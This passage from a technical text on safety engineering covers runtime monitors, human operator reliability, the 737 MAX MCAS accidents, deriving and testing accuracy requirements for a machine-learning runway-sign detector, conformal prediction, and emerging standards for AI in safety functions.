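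The monitor can also break without anyone noticing. If its hardware fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and technicians test it once a year, it will be out of action about 4% of the time, more than the 1% of misses. A daily self-test reduces this to about 0.01%.

### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that checks a car's steering ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the monitor will intervene needlessly about once every three hours. The component produces an unsafe output once in 1,000 hours, so there will be about 360 false alarms for every unsafe output.

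If each needless emergency stop had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, the monitor would cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ crashes an hour, more than the 10⁻⁵ unsafe outputs an hour it was supposed to let through. Engineers therefore need a target for false alarms as well as for misses. Air Combat Command reports that Auto GCAS is required to activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes two aircraft incidents that show the difficulty. In one, in 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly and rolled very fast. Its monitoring software treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, so it flagged a data connection as failed and reset it. The pilots lost their main displays during the recovery.

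In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. The two researchers would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

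### When multiplication is easier to defend

Littlewood and Rushby also found a way to calculate the reliability of such a pair without assuming that the two channels fail independently. They started from Sizewell B, which has a complex software-based protection system and a much simpler hardwired backup. Channel A, the complex one, fails on a demand with probability pA. Channel B is so simple that it may have no design faults. They replace B's failure rate with pB, the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand.

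The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, they assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. So

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

The last step requires independence, but this is much easier to justify than independence between the two channels' failures. Engineers cannot simply multiply two failure rates, because a demand that defeats one channel is often hard for the other too. But whether B contains a fault does not vary from one demand to the next, so A's failure on today's demand does not change it.

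This settles the matter only if somebody knows pA and pB. In practice assessors estimate both, and one mistake can affect both estimates, for example if the two design teams misunderstood the same safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + PA × PB

With C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works the same example with PB = 10⁻³ and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Making the backup ten times less likely to be imperfect reduces the bound by less than half, because C now accounts for most of it.

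For a monitor, the calculation uses A's failure rate per hour instead of its probability of failure on demand. The shared term covers failures of sensors and other equipment that both parts use. For example, if a component produces 10⁻³ unsafe outputs an hour and its monitor has a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect, the combined failure rate is 10⁻⁶ an hour plus the rate of shared failures.

The 1% from the previous example cannot be used as PB in this formula. A monitor that misses 1% of cases is certainly imperfect, so PB is 1 and the monitor does not reduce the calculated probability of failure. The method suits a monitor that engineers can fully specify and mathematically prove correct, such as one that compares an altitude with a limit. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has much experience in estimating the probability of imperfection. Their value of 10⁻² is deliberately cautious but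 still a judgement. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the work to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

### Where the design does not work

A monitor can easily check an altitude limit. To check reliably whether a shape is a pedestrian, it would need to recognise people, so it would be about as complicated as the network it was checking. Cofer describes perception as a strength of neural networks and also as the hardest function to verify.

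Designers can sometimes give the monitor an easier task. The warehouse monitor brakes for any object within 3.6 m, so it doesn't need to distinguish people from other objects, but the robot also stops for boxes. On a motorway, braking hard for every plastic bag would be dangerous, so the monitor would have to distinguish bags from children.

The backup must also be able to bring the system to a safe state. A robot can stop and a reactor can shut down, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new hazard. An airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so its backup must be able to fly and land it.

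If both parts share a sensor, poor data from it can make them fail together, however different their software is. In the previous section's example, low sun made both sign-detecting networks fail. Auto GCAS depends on satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, according to AFRL, so an error in either could make it fail even if its software is flawless.

A monitor also protects only against the dangers its designers chose to check for. In simulated driving tests, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that monitoring the vehicle's immediate safety was not enough when the high-level commands were faulty. For example, a car following a faulty command can drive to the wrong place while keeping a safe distance from everything around it.

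### The operator as a component

When nobody can build a suitable monitor or backup, designers often give the job to a person. ASTM explicitly allows a human to serve as the recovery function. People fail too, and engineers have been estimating the probability of human failure for decades.

The best-known method is THERP, which Swain and Guttmann published in 1983 for American nuclear plants. An analyst divides a task into steps, looks up an error probability for each and adjusts it for stress and other conditions. Someone following a long written procedure skips a given step about 3 times in 1,000 if they tick off each item, and about 1 time in 100 if they do not. For diagnosing an abnormal event, the probability of failure depends mainly on time:

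| Time since the first clear sign | Probability that the control-room crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |

THERP also accounts for people influencing each other. If an operator and a supervisor each missed a problem 1% of the time, independently, both would miss it once in 10,000 times. With what THERP calls high dependence, the supervisor misses (1 + 0.01)/2, or about 50%, of the problems the operator misses, so both miss a problem about once in 200 times.

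HEART, a quicker method that Williams introduced in the 1980s, starts with an error probability for a general type of task, such as 0.003 for changing the state of a system by following a procedure with some checking. Severe time pressure can multiply this by up to 11 and inexperience by up to 3. If the analyst judges that 40% of the first effect and 50% of the second apply, the factors are 1 + 10 × 0.4 = 5 and 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and the estimate becomes 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03. Much of the data behind both methods is expert judgement, and an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of three or more.

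Process plants usually assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. This figure applies only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment that caused the problem, the operator has a clear written response, and there is enough time to carry it out, often at least 10 or 20 minutes. For a component with 10⁻³ unsafe outputs an hour, an operator under these conditions reduces the accident rate to 10⁻⁴ an hour.

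### People are poor at watching for rare failures

The figure of 0.1 applies when an alarm sounds. An operator who has to notice a usually reliable machine's mistake without one will probably do much worse.

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simple simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant.

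A monitoring aid can even make people less attentive to problems they would have caught alone. In a simulated flight task reported by Skitka and colleagues in 1999, students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events, while students with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to point out. Trained operators may do better than students in a laboratory, but the experiments had far more failures than a good component would. With 10⁻³ unsafe outputs an hour, someone who supervises the component for 2,000 hours a year will encounter about two a year. A legal duty to provide human oversight, which a later section covers, does not make these failures easier to notice.

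A backup also needs enough time to act, so a person is the wrong choice if the safe region leaves only two seconds for recovery. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that has to predict danger early enough for a test pilot to abort the manoeuvre.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX because its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). When the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. MCAS could activate repeatedly, and Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' manual.

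Boeing's safety assessment classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic. The assessment assumed that pilots would notice the nose dropping, correct it within a few seconds and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moves the tail. FAA guidance allows this assumption that the crew will make no mistakes.

On 29 October 2018 the sensor MCAS was using on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. From take-off, the control column shook and the pilots received warnings about airspeed and altitude. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times but never switched off the motor, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had met the same fault on the previous flight, but they switched off the motor and landed safely with help from a third pilot in the cockpit.

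The FAA then ordered that pilots be reminded of the procedure. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight shortly after take-off. The crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel that adjusts the tail. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

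The NTSB's 2019 review of Boeing's assumptions found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause the movement in service. The test pilots therefore saw one clear symptom, without the alarms the two crews faced. THERP's table gives a control-room crew no chance of diagnosing a problem in the first minute. The table does not apply directly to pilots, who train to react to some emergencies from memory, but it suggests that assuming near-certain success within seconds is very optimistic.

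Even a small rate of crew error would have been too high. After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing left MCAS unchanged, even assuming that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the control column. A simple monitor like this comparison suits the problem because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. The comparison would have caught the 21-degree error on the Lion Air flight without any help from the crew.

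## Deriving the accuracy a machine-learning component must have

When designers cannot put a monitor behind a trained model, they have to work out how accurate the model itself must be. The runway-sign detector from the first section is such a case, because no simple comparison can show that the network has missed a sign. Pai derives the accuracy the detector needs, starting from aviation's severity scale and ending with a number of test images.

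### From flight hours to signs

The detector is part of an emergency braking system, but Pai considers only its warning to the crew. Pilots still have to look for "No Entry" signs themselves, so the safety assessment classifies a failure of the warning as minor, which allows at most 10⁻³ failures per flight hour.

Under the fault tree, the trained component may fail in this way 4 × 10⁻⁴ times per flight. An average flight lasts four hours, so this is 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, a tenth of the limit for the whole function. The aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the per-flight figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi, which in effect allows the component to overlook one sign in 5,000.

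An aircraft taxiing at the maximum 30 knots covers 15.4 m a second, and the network has to detect a sign from up to 85 m away. The aircraft travels 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The camera therefore has to supply roughly ten images a second to give the network 12 images in which to find each sign.

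### From signs to single images

The component confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it overlooks the sign when the network misses it in 7 or more. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image, and assume that misses are independent. Then

P(sign overlooked) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images fail. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the others bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. That is a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. The total reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

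A network that misses a sign in one image out of ten would therefore be good enough. Requiring fewer detections would make the limit on p even more lenient:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Signs overlooked if p = 0.1 | Highest p that meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.172 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.124 |
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.083 |

Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) had analysed the same system a year earlier in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. According to Pai, they required 5 detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19, using a Poisson distribution that they acknowledged was less precise than the binomial. Under the binomial, a system with those values would overlook about 4 signs in 10,000, twice Pai's target. Pai also corrects their fault tree, which treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, even though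 a warning can fail to appear while all the equipment is working.

Pai's calculation leaves out false alarms, and Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. Suppose the network also detects a sign that isn't there in one image out of ten, again independently. A ten-minute taxi contains about 500 sequences of 12 images. If 6 detections are needed, the crew would get a false warning about once every four taxis. If 5 are needed, they would get about two per taxi. The safety assessment applies the limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour to false warnings too, so this network would be unacceptable even though it meets Pai's requirement for misses.

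### How many test images

Pai works out the size of the test with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured rate is likely to be from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of independent test images, ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a larger gap. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the difference between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. So n must be at least ln 2,000 / (2 × 0.012²), which rounds up to 26,393 images.

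The formula works for any distribution of images, which makes it pessimistic. A normal approximation would need only about 6,800 images for the same ε and δ. With either method, halving ε quadruples the number of images needed.

All of these images must contain a sign, and collecting independent ones is harder than it looks from the total. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. If the 12 images from one approach to a sign were independent, the engineers would need 2,200 approaches. If the misses in any two of those 12 images have a correlation of 0.5, the 12 together contain less information than two independent images, and the engineers need about 14,300 approaches.

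### When twelve images fail together

Correlation between the images causes a much larger error in the binomial sum. A low sun can spoil all 12 images, since the aircraft moves only 1.5 m between one image and the next at full taxiing speed. If all 12 images always succeed or fail together, the component misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

Less extreme cases are also bad. In this example, the network misses the sign in every image on some approaches, and its misses are independent on the rest. Its average miss rate per image is always 0.1:

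| Approaches on which every image fails | Miss rate on other approaches | Signs overlooked | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| 0.1% | 0.099 | 0.00105 | 5 times |
| 1% | 0.091 | 0.0100 | 50 times |
| 10% | 0 | 0.1 | 500 times |

The formulas of Dmitriev and Pai give results that differ by a factor of about two, so the choice between them matters much less than the independence assumption. If a stricter target let the component overlook only 2 signs in a million, the binomial sum would still allow a miss rate of 0.06 per image. This is half the rate allowed under the original target, but halving the rate makes the component a hundred times safer only if the images are independent.

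Whether errors come in runs depends on their cause. According to Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, an isolated error may disappear when a single pixel changes, so the component is no more likely than usual to fail on the next image. Errors tend to continue from one image to the next in conditions that are inherently difficult or that had little training data. *The missing link* (2021), a safety case for driving perception, treats errors in locating an oncoming car as independent when rain causes them, but not when the car's reflective surface does, because the reflections are there in every image.

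Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but replies that the assumption is used only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify with real, correlated sequences. This reply works for the requirement on whole signs, because engineers can count overlooked signs directly in a test on real approaches, whatever the correlation. The reply fails for the requirement on single images, because the network in the third row of the table meets that requirement and still overlooks 50 times as many signs as allowed.

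Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, and that any network verified against the requirements will therefore meet the safety target. This conclusion holds only if the verification includes the requirement on whole signs. The figure of 0.1 is useful for rejecting poor networks early but is not enough to justify accepting a network.

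Testing whole approaches may not require more testing. By the 3/T rule, 15,000 independent approaches without an overlooked sign would show with 95% confidence that the component meets the target. That is close to the number needed for the image test at a correlation of 0.5, although Pai's test requires higher confidence. But a component that overlooks only 5 signs in 100,000 has a 47% chance of passing.

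### Which errors count

Developers often report *accuracy*, the share of all answers that are right. If 1% of images contain a sign, a detector that always answers "no sign" is 99% accurate but misses every sign. Pai therefore uses the share of real signs that the network misses.

Not every missed detection is dangerous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching another that has stopped ahead, and counts a miss as hazardous only inside a region of interest. The car's software keeps tracking the stopped vehicle until the network has missed it nine times in a row, and five further misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 10%, the probability of fourteen in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if a reflection causes the first miss and stays in view, the probability could be close to 10%.

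Simulations also suggest that long runs of misses are the main danger. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated one car following another and varied the overall detection rate and the length of the gaps between detections. Gap length affected collisions much more, and a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short enough. A requirement for such a system should therefore limit how long the network may lose an object, as well as how often.

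Engineers can also take into account that many misses happen when nothing dangerous is going on. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) starts from a target for the whole vehicle and estimates how often driving at each speed produces a potentially dangerous situation. It then calculates how rare severe perception misses must be for the car to match human drivers. The simplest version assumes that misses are equally likely at all speeds, which may be wrong because the car has to detect objects further away at higher speeds.

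### An average can hide a dangerous subgroup

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes the hazard of a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not adequately represent some groups of patients. The classifier is more likely to mistake a cancer for something harmless on non-white skin. Suppose it misses 5% of cancers on light skin and 40% on dark skin, and 95% of the test pictures show light skin. Its average miss rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 6.75%, which does not reveal the 40% miss rate on dark skin.

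A large test set does not solve this problem by itself. If 1% of Pai's 26,393 images show a low sun, that is only 264 images. By the same formula, the measured miss rate for low sun could be wrong by 0.12 instead of 0.012, so the test could not reliably distinguish a miss rate of 10% from 20%. Measuring the miss rate for each important condition as precisely as the average takes another 26,393 images of that condition.

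Engineers can photograph many more signs in low sun than pilots normally encounter, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service. Zhao recommends this kind of correction whenever testers deliberately choose difficult cases. Engineers should also set a limit for each condition, because a correct average can still hide poor accuracy in one condition.

This works only for conditions that somebody has thought to list. Cima and colleagues suggest measuring simple properties of the images, such as brightness and contrast, over the whole image and in parts of it. These measurements can reveal, for example, that the network performs poorly when the sign is dark and the rest of the image is bright.

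### What conformal prediction guarantees

Some designers want the model to output how uncertain each answer is. Most classifiers already give a confidence score, but it can be misleading. Answers given with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time, but Cima and colleagues note that this is often not true of modern networks.

*Conformal prediction* replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Engineers run the finished model on separate calibration images with known answers, and score how badly its output fits the right answer for each. They then choose the lowest threshold that covers about 90% of these scores. For a new image, the set includes every answer whose score is within the threshold. If the set contains both "sign" and "no sign", the system can warn the crew to be safe.

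For a measurement, the set is a range of values. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to networks that draw a box around a runway for vision-based landing, enlarging each box to allow for errors in its position. The guarantee concerns the runway's position, so the risk that the network misses a runway needs separate evidence.

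The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, and for any number of calibration images. It requires the calibration images and the new image to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. For engineers, the limitation lies in what the 90% refers to.

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have drawn, but most engineers calibrate a system once and then use it many times. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on microscope images of colon tissue. With 10 calibration images and a target of 90%, 19% of the calibrations produced prediction sets that contained the right answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared.

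A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. With 10 calibration images, the threshold is the worst of the 10 scores. It covers less than 85% of future cases if all 10 images come from the easiest 85%. The probability of this is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

With the older statistical method, engineers needed 299 scenes to be 95% confident that the warehouse robot's distance margin covered 99% of cases. Conformal prediction guarantees 99% coverage on average after only 99 scenes, but a robot calibrated once on 99 scenes has a 37% chance of covering less than 99% of cases. The older method's guarantee is therefore more useful for a part that engineers calibrate once.

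The 90% is also an average over conditions. If dusk makes up 5% of operation, a system can be right 92% of the time in daylight and 52% at dusk and still reach 90%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average coverage does not imply coverage for any subgroup. Engineers can calibrate separately for known groups, but *CONFEX* (2025) cites proofs that an exact guarantee for every individual input is impossible without assumptions about the distribution, unless the inputs are discrete.

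Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in service. According to *JUCAL* (2026), the guarantee can fail catastrophically when the mix of inputs changes, even if the right answer for each input stays the same. A system calibrated in summer could fail this way in winter, when the sun is low more often. Successive camera images are also a problem because they depend on one another. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) proves a guarantee for non-exchangeable data, but with three penalty terms subtracted from the promised coverage. When the target is one error in 5,000, even a small penalty could use up the whole error allowance.

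### Should a model have a failure probability at all?

Pai puts the network's mistakes into the fault tree as an event with a probability, although normal practice allows this only for hardware failures. Pai justifies this with the error frequency from the first section, and proves that this frequency equals what machine-learning researchers call the generalization error, provided that every wrong answer counts as one error. Developers already estimate the generalization error when they test a model.

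Zhao makes the same case for software in general. An assessor doesn't know which inputs will trigger a failure or which inputs will arrive, and both uncertainties need to be expressed as probabilities. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) adds that claims about safety-critical reliability are quantitative, so estimates for a model have to be used in calculating the reliability of the whole system.

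Khlaaf thinks hardware methods do not suit learned systems because these methods assume random failures at measured rates, whereas a model's failures are systematic. In Khlaaf's view, measuring systematic failures as if they were random is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the flaws that cause them. Khlaaf cites Koopman's textbook on embedded software in support, and Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* for the connection between such failures and the system's intended behaviour. Khlaaf relies on Dobbe's *System safety and artificial intelligence* for the argument that reliable components are not enough for safety.

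"Infeasible" is too strong for the sign detector, because an airline fleet could record fifteen thousand approaches, although doing so would be expensive. The word does fit a target such as 10⁻⁹ per hour, which testing cannot demonstrate for ordinary software either.

Another of Khlaaf's points actually helps Pai. Khlaaf observes that many of the techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification, do not yet transfer to trained models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. If careful development gives less assurance, engineers need measured performance more. Khlaaf's own method also ranks each hazard by its severity and likelihood, but leaves the problem of estimating the likelihood to future research. (The next section covers the position of the draft aviation standard.)

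The two sides agree that a claim about a model needs a stated operating domain. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The expected score is 87% if nine tasks in ten resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, and 59% if those proportions are reversed. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed mix of tasks, so it has no single failure probability. Khlaaf's objection is much stronger for such a chatbot than for a camera that looks for one kind of sign.

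Khlaaf is also right that a whole system can be dangerous in ways that one component's failure rate doesn't reflect. Pai's target depends on grading a missed warning as minor, which assumes that pilots keep looking for signs themselves. After a few hundred correct warnings, they may look less carefully, as the students with an automated aid in the previous section did. A missed warning could then be a major failure, with a limit 100 times stricter. The engineers would need 1.5 million clean approaches instead of 15,000, and they could not have discovered this by testing the network on images.

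## Meeting the standards and laws for machine learning in safety functions

A sign detector that passes its test on 15,000 approaches still needs a regulator's approval before it can be used in flight. The network that finds people near the warehouse robot will also need approval if the robot's brakes depend on it. Until recently, approvers had little guidance because safety standards either ignored trained models or advised against them. Committees and legislators have since written a great deal, but much of it is still in draft and hardly any gives a figure for how accurate a model must be.

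How binding a document is depends on its type. A law such as the Machinery Regulation binds everyone who sells a machine in the EU. A standard binds a company only if a law, regulator or contract refers to it, though assessors usually expect compliance. Committees issue a *technical specification* when they want to set requirements but do not think the subject is ready for a full standard. A *technical report* only provides information, so a company cannot claim to comply with one.

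### The old advice against AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI once, in a table of software techniques. The entry is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and covers only programs that use AI to work out how a system should respond to a fault. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarises it more broadly, saying that the standard is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and that AI is "not recommended" above that level. An assessor with no other guidance may well apply the entry to a network that finds people in camera images, even though such a network does something quite different.

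"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that developers may still use such a technique if they justify it. But in 2010 nobody had agreed on what a good justification for a trained model would contain.

The European railway software standard, EN 50716, has a similar entry for AI and machine learning, and readers misunderstood it often enough for the committee to draft an amendment. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) clarifies that the entry applies to software running in the railway system, not to the tools developers use. The amendment adds guidance but no new technical requirements, and CENELEC does not expect to publish it before April 2027.

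CENELEC also lists four problems that it is not yet confident anyone can solve, even with techniques now in development. Engineers have to show that the training data are complete and accurate enough, verify a trained structure that they cannot analyse, check that the model has learned the right function, and deal with small, deliberate changes to the input that alter the model's answer. The training program is ordinary software, and its developers can follow the usual rules for the required SIL. Following those rules does not solve the four problems, which all concern what the model has learned.

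### Three classes and six levels

The first general guidance on AI in safety functions was a technical report, TR 5469, published in January 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It observes that mature safety standards did not deal with AI at the time, and that some explicitly prohibited it. (The first edition of IEC 61511, with its rule against AI in controllers accepted on prior use, is an example.)

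The technical report sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well engineers can assess it. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. A small decision tree might qualify, since an engineer can read every branch. Existing standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that together reduce the risk sufficiently. Nobody knows of a sufficient set of methods for class III.

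It also defines usage levels, based on what the AI does in the system:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | A network decides when the robot brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the laser scanner and alerts a technician |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A model drafts the braking program |
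| C | Outside the safety system, but able to affect it indirectly | A network steers the robot, and bad steering makes the brakes act more often |
| D | Outside the safety system and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer counts boxes |

A designer can change the level without changing the model. If the warehouse uses its network to control braking, the use is level A1, and engineers must provide evidence for the network as part of a safety function. If a laser scanner and a simple monitor control the brakes, the same network is at level C. Engineers then mainly need to know how often the network's behaviour will require the monitor to act.

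The class is harder to determine. The network that finds people is probably class II if the warehouse's operating domain is narrow and the network can be tested thoroughly. A general-purpose chatbot that decided when to brake would almost certainly be class III, and the technical report gives no way to accept a class III component in a safety function.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft, describes three stages of work for class II: collecting data, training the model, and using it to produce outputs. At each stage, engineers choose desirable properties, such as robustness, and then methods and acceptance criteria for each property. Engineers also set the numerical limits, which TR 5469 does not specify. For accuracy, the criteria can apply to single pixels, images, sequences of images or the whole dataset. This choice matters for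 the runway-sign detector, because a network can meet its limit for single images and still miss 50 times as many signs as allowed.

Egawa and Mariani also describe protecting the system with a conventional backup or limits on the AI's actions, with voting among several models as the option when neither is possible. Putting voting last is sensible because models often make the same mistakes. To make the models differ, they suggest using separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. Different sensors look the most valuable, since separate teams alone did not produce independent failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

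### What the new edition of IEC 61508 adds

The third edition of IEC 61508, whose final vote closed in November 2026, uses the classes from TR 5469. Under the 2025 voting draft of Part 1, the standard applies unchanged to class I software. For class II, developers must also meet a new technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft has no equivalent provision for class III, though it allows a SIL for the hardware that runs such software.

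In the draft of Part 3, on software, IEC listed classes II and III together without the condition in the draft of Part 1. This does not by itself permit class III software, because Part 3 is valid only in conjunction with Part 1. Part 3 also has an annex on "data driven systems", but its headings concern systems that users configure with parameters, not trained models.

The new edition of IEC 61508 has no detailed rules on training data or accuracy. IEC describes the change to Part 1 as a clarification of scope, with references to guidance elsewhere. A company that wants a SIL 2 function containing a class II network can assess the hardware and the surrounding program under IEC 61508, but the evidence for the network itself has to follow TS 22440.

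That specification was unfinished when the final draft went to its vote-preparation stage. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, Part 1 will set requirements for the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, for use alongside existing safety standards. On 11 April 2026, ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples. BSI says experts in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. If the standard comes out in early 2027, as expected, before the specification, developers of class II software will have to agree on a draft with their assessor.

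### Aviation: supervised models up to DAL C

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are jointly writing *ARP6983 / ED-324* (draft 7, 2025), a guideline for trained models in aircraft and air traffic control. The first issue covers only supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers, and only if they stop learning before they enter service. Applicants may not use it for anything more critical than DAL C, or the equivalent levels for ground systems (AL 3 and SWAL 2).

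DAL C normally applies where a failure would be major, and such a failure may happen at most 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. The sign detector fits within this limit because its missed warnings count as minor, and it would still fit if pilots began to rely on it and missed warnings were regraded as major. If a network's mistakes could cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure, the design would have to depend on it less, for example by adding a monitor or an independent backup.

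SAE International and EUROCAE justify the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The 3/T rule is a separate reason to set the limit at about that level. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a fleet or a good simulator could provide, but supporting the next grade, 10⁻⁷, takes 30 million hours.

The first issue does not cover information security or human factors. The second omission is a gap for the sign detector, because the severity of a missed warning depends on how pilots behave.

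The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first SAE ballot. It planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but warned that these dates could change. An applicant should therefore check which version, if any, the regulator will accept. A second issue of the document is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

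In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI and ways of complying with them. The specifications cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and EASA plans a later proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA's concept paper explains the technical thinking in more detail. Its second issue came out in 2024, and EASA has proposed a third. An applicant can use these documents to prepare for discussions with EASA, but they are not yet binding rules.

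The FAA published a roadmap in 2024 and a further report in June 2026, neither of which is a regulation. In the roadmap, the FAA separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. It also asks engineers not to personify AI, because responsibility stays with the people who design and operate the system.

### How a model can be "correct" and still make mistakes

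SAE International and EUROCAE say that a deployed model is software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which at first seems to contradict this.

The two statements are consistent if the requirement allows some mistakes. Suppose the sign detector may overlook at most one sign in 5,000. A model that overlooks one in 20,000 meets the requirement and is correct, and one that overlooks one in 1,000 is incorrect. A model cannot be partly qualified, for example "95% qualified". A wrong answer from ordinary software usually reveals a defect, but a single overlooked sign does not show whether the model meets its requirement. A qualified model may also have open problem reports, which are records of known faults that the applicant has not yet fixed.

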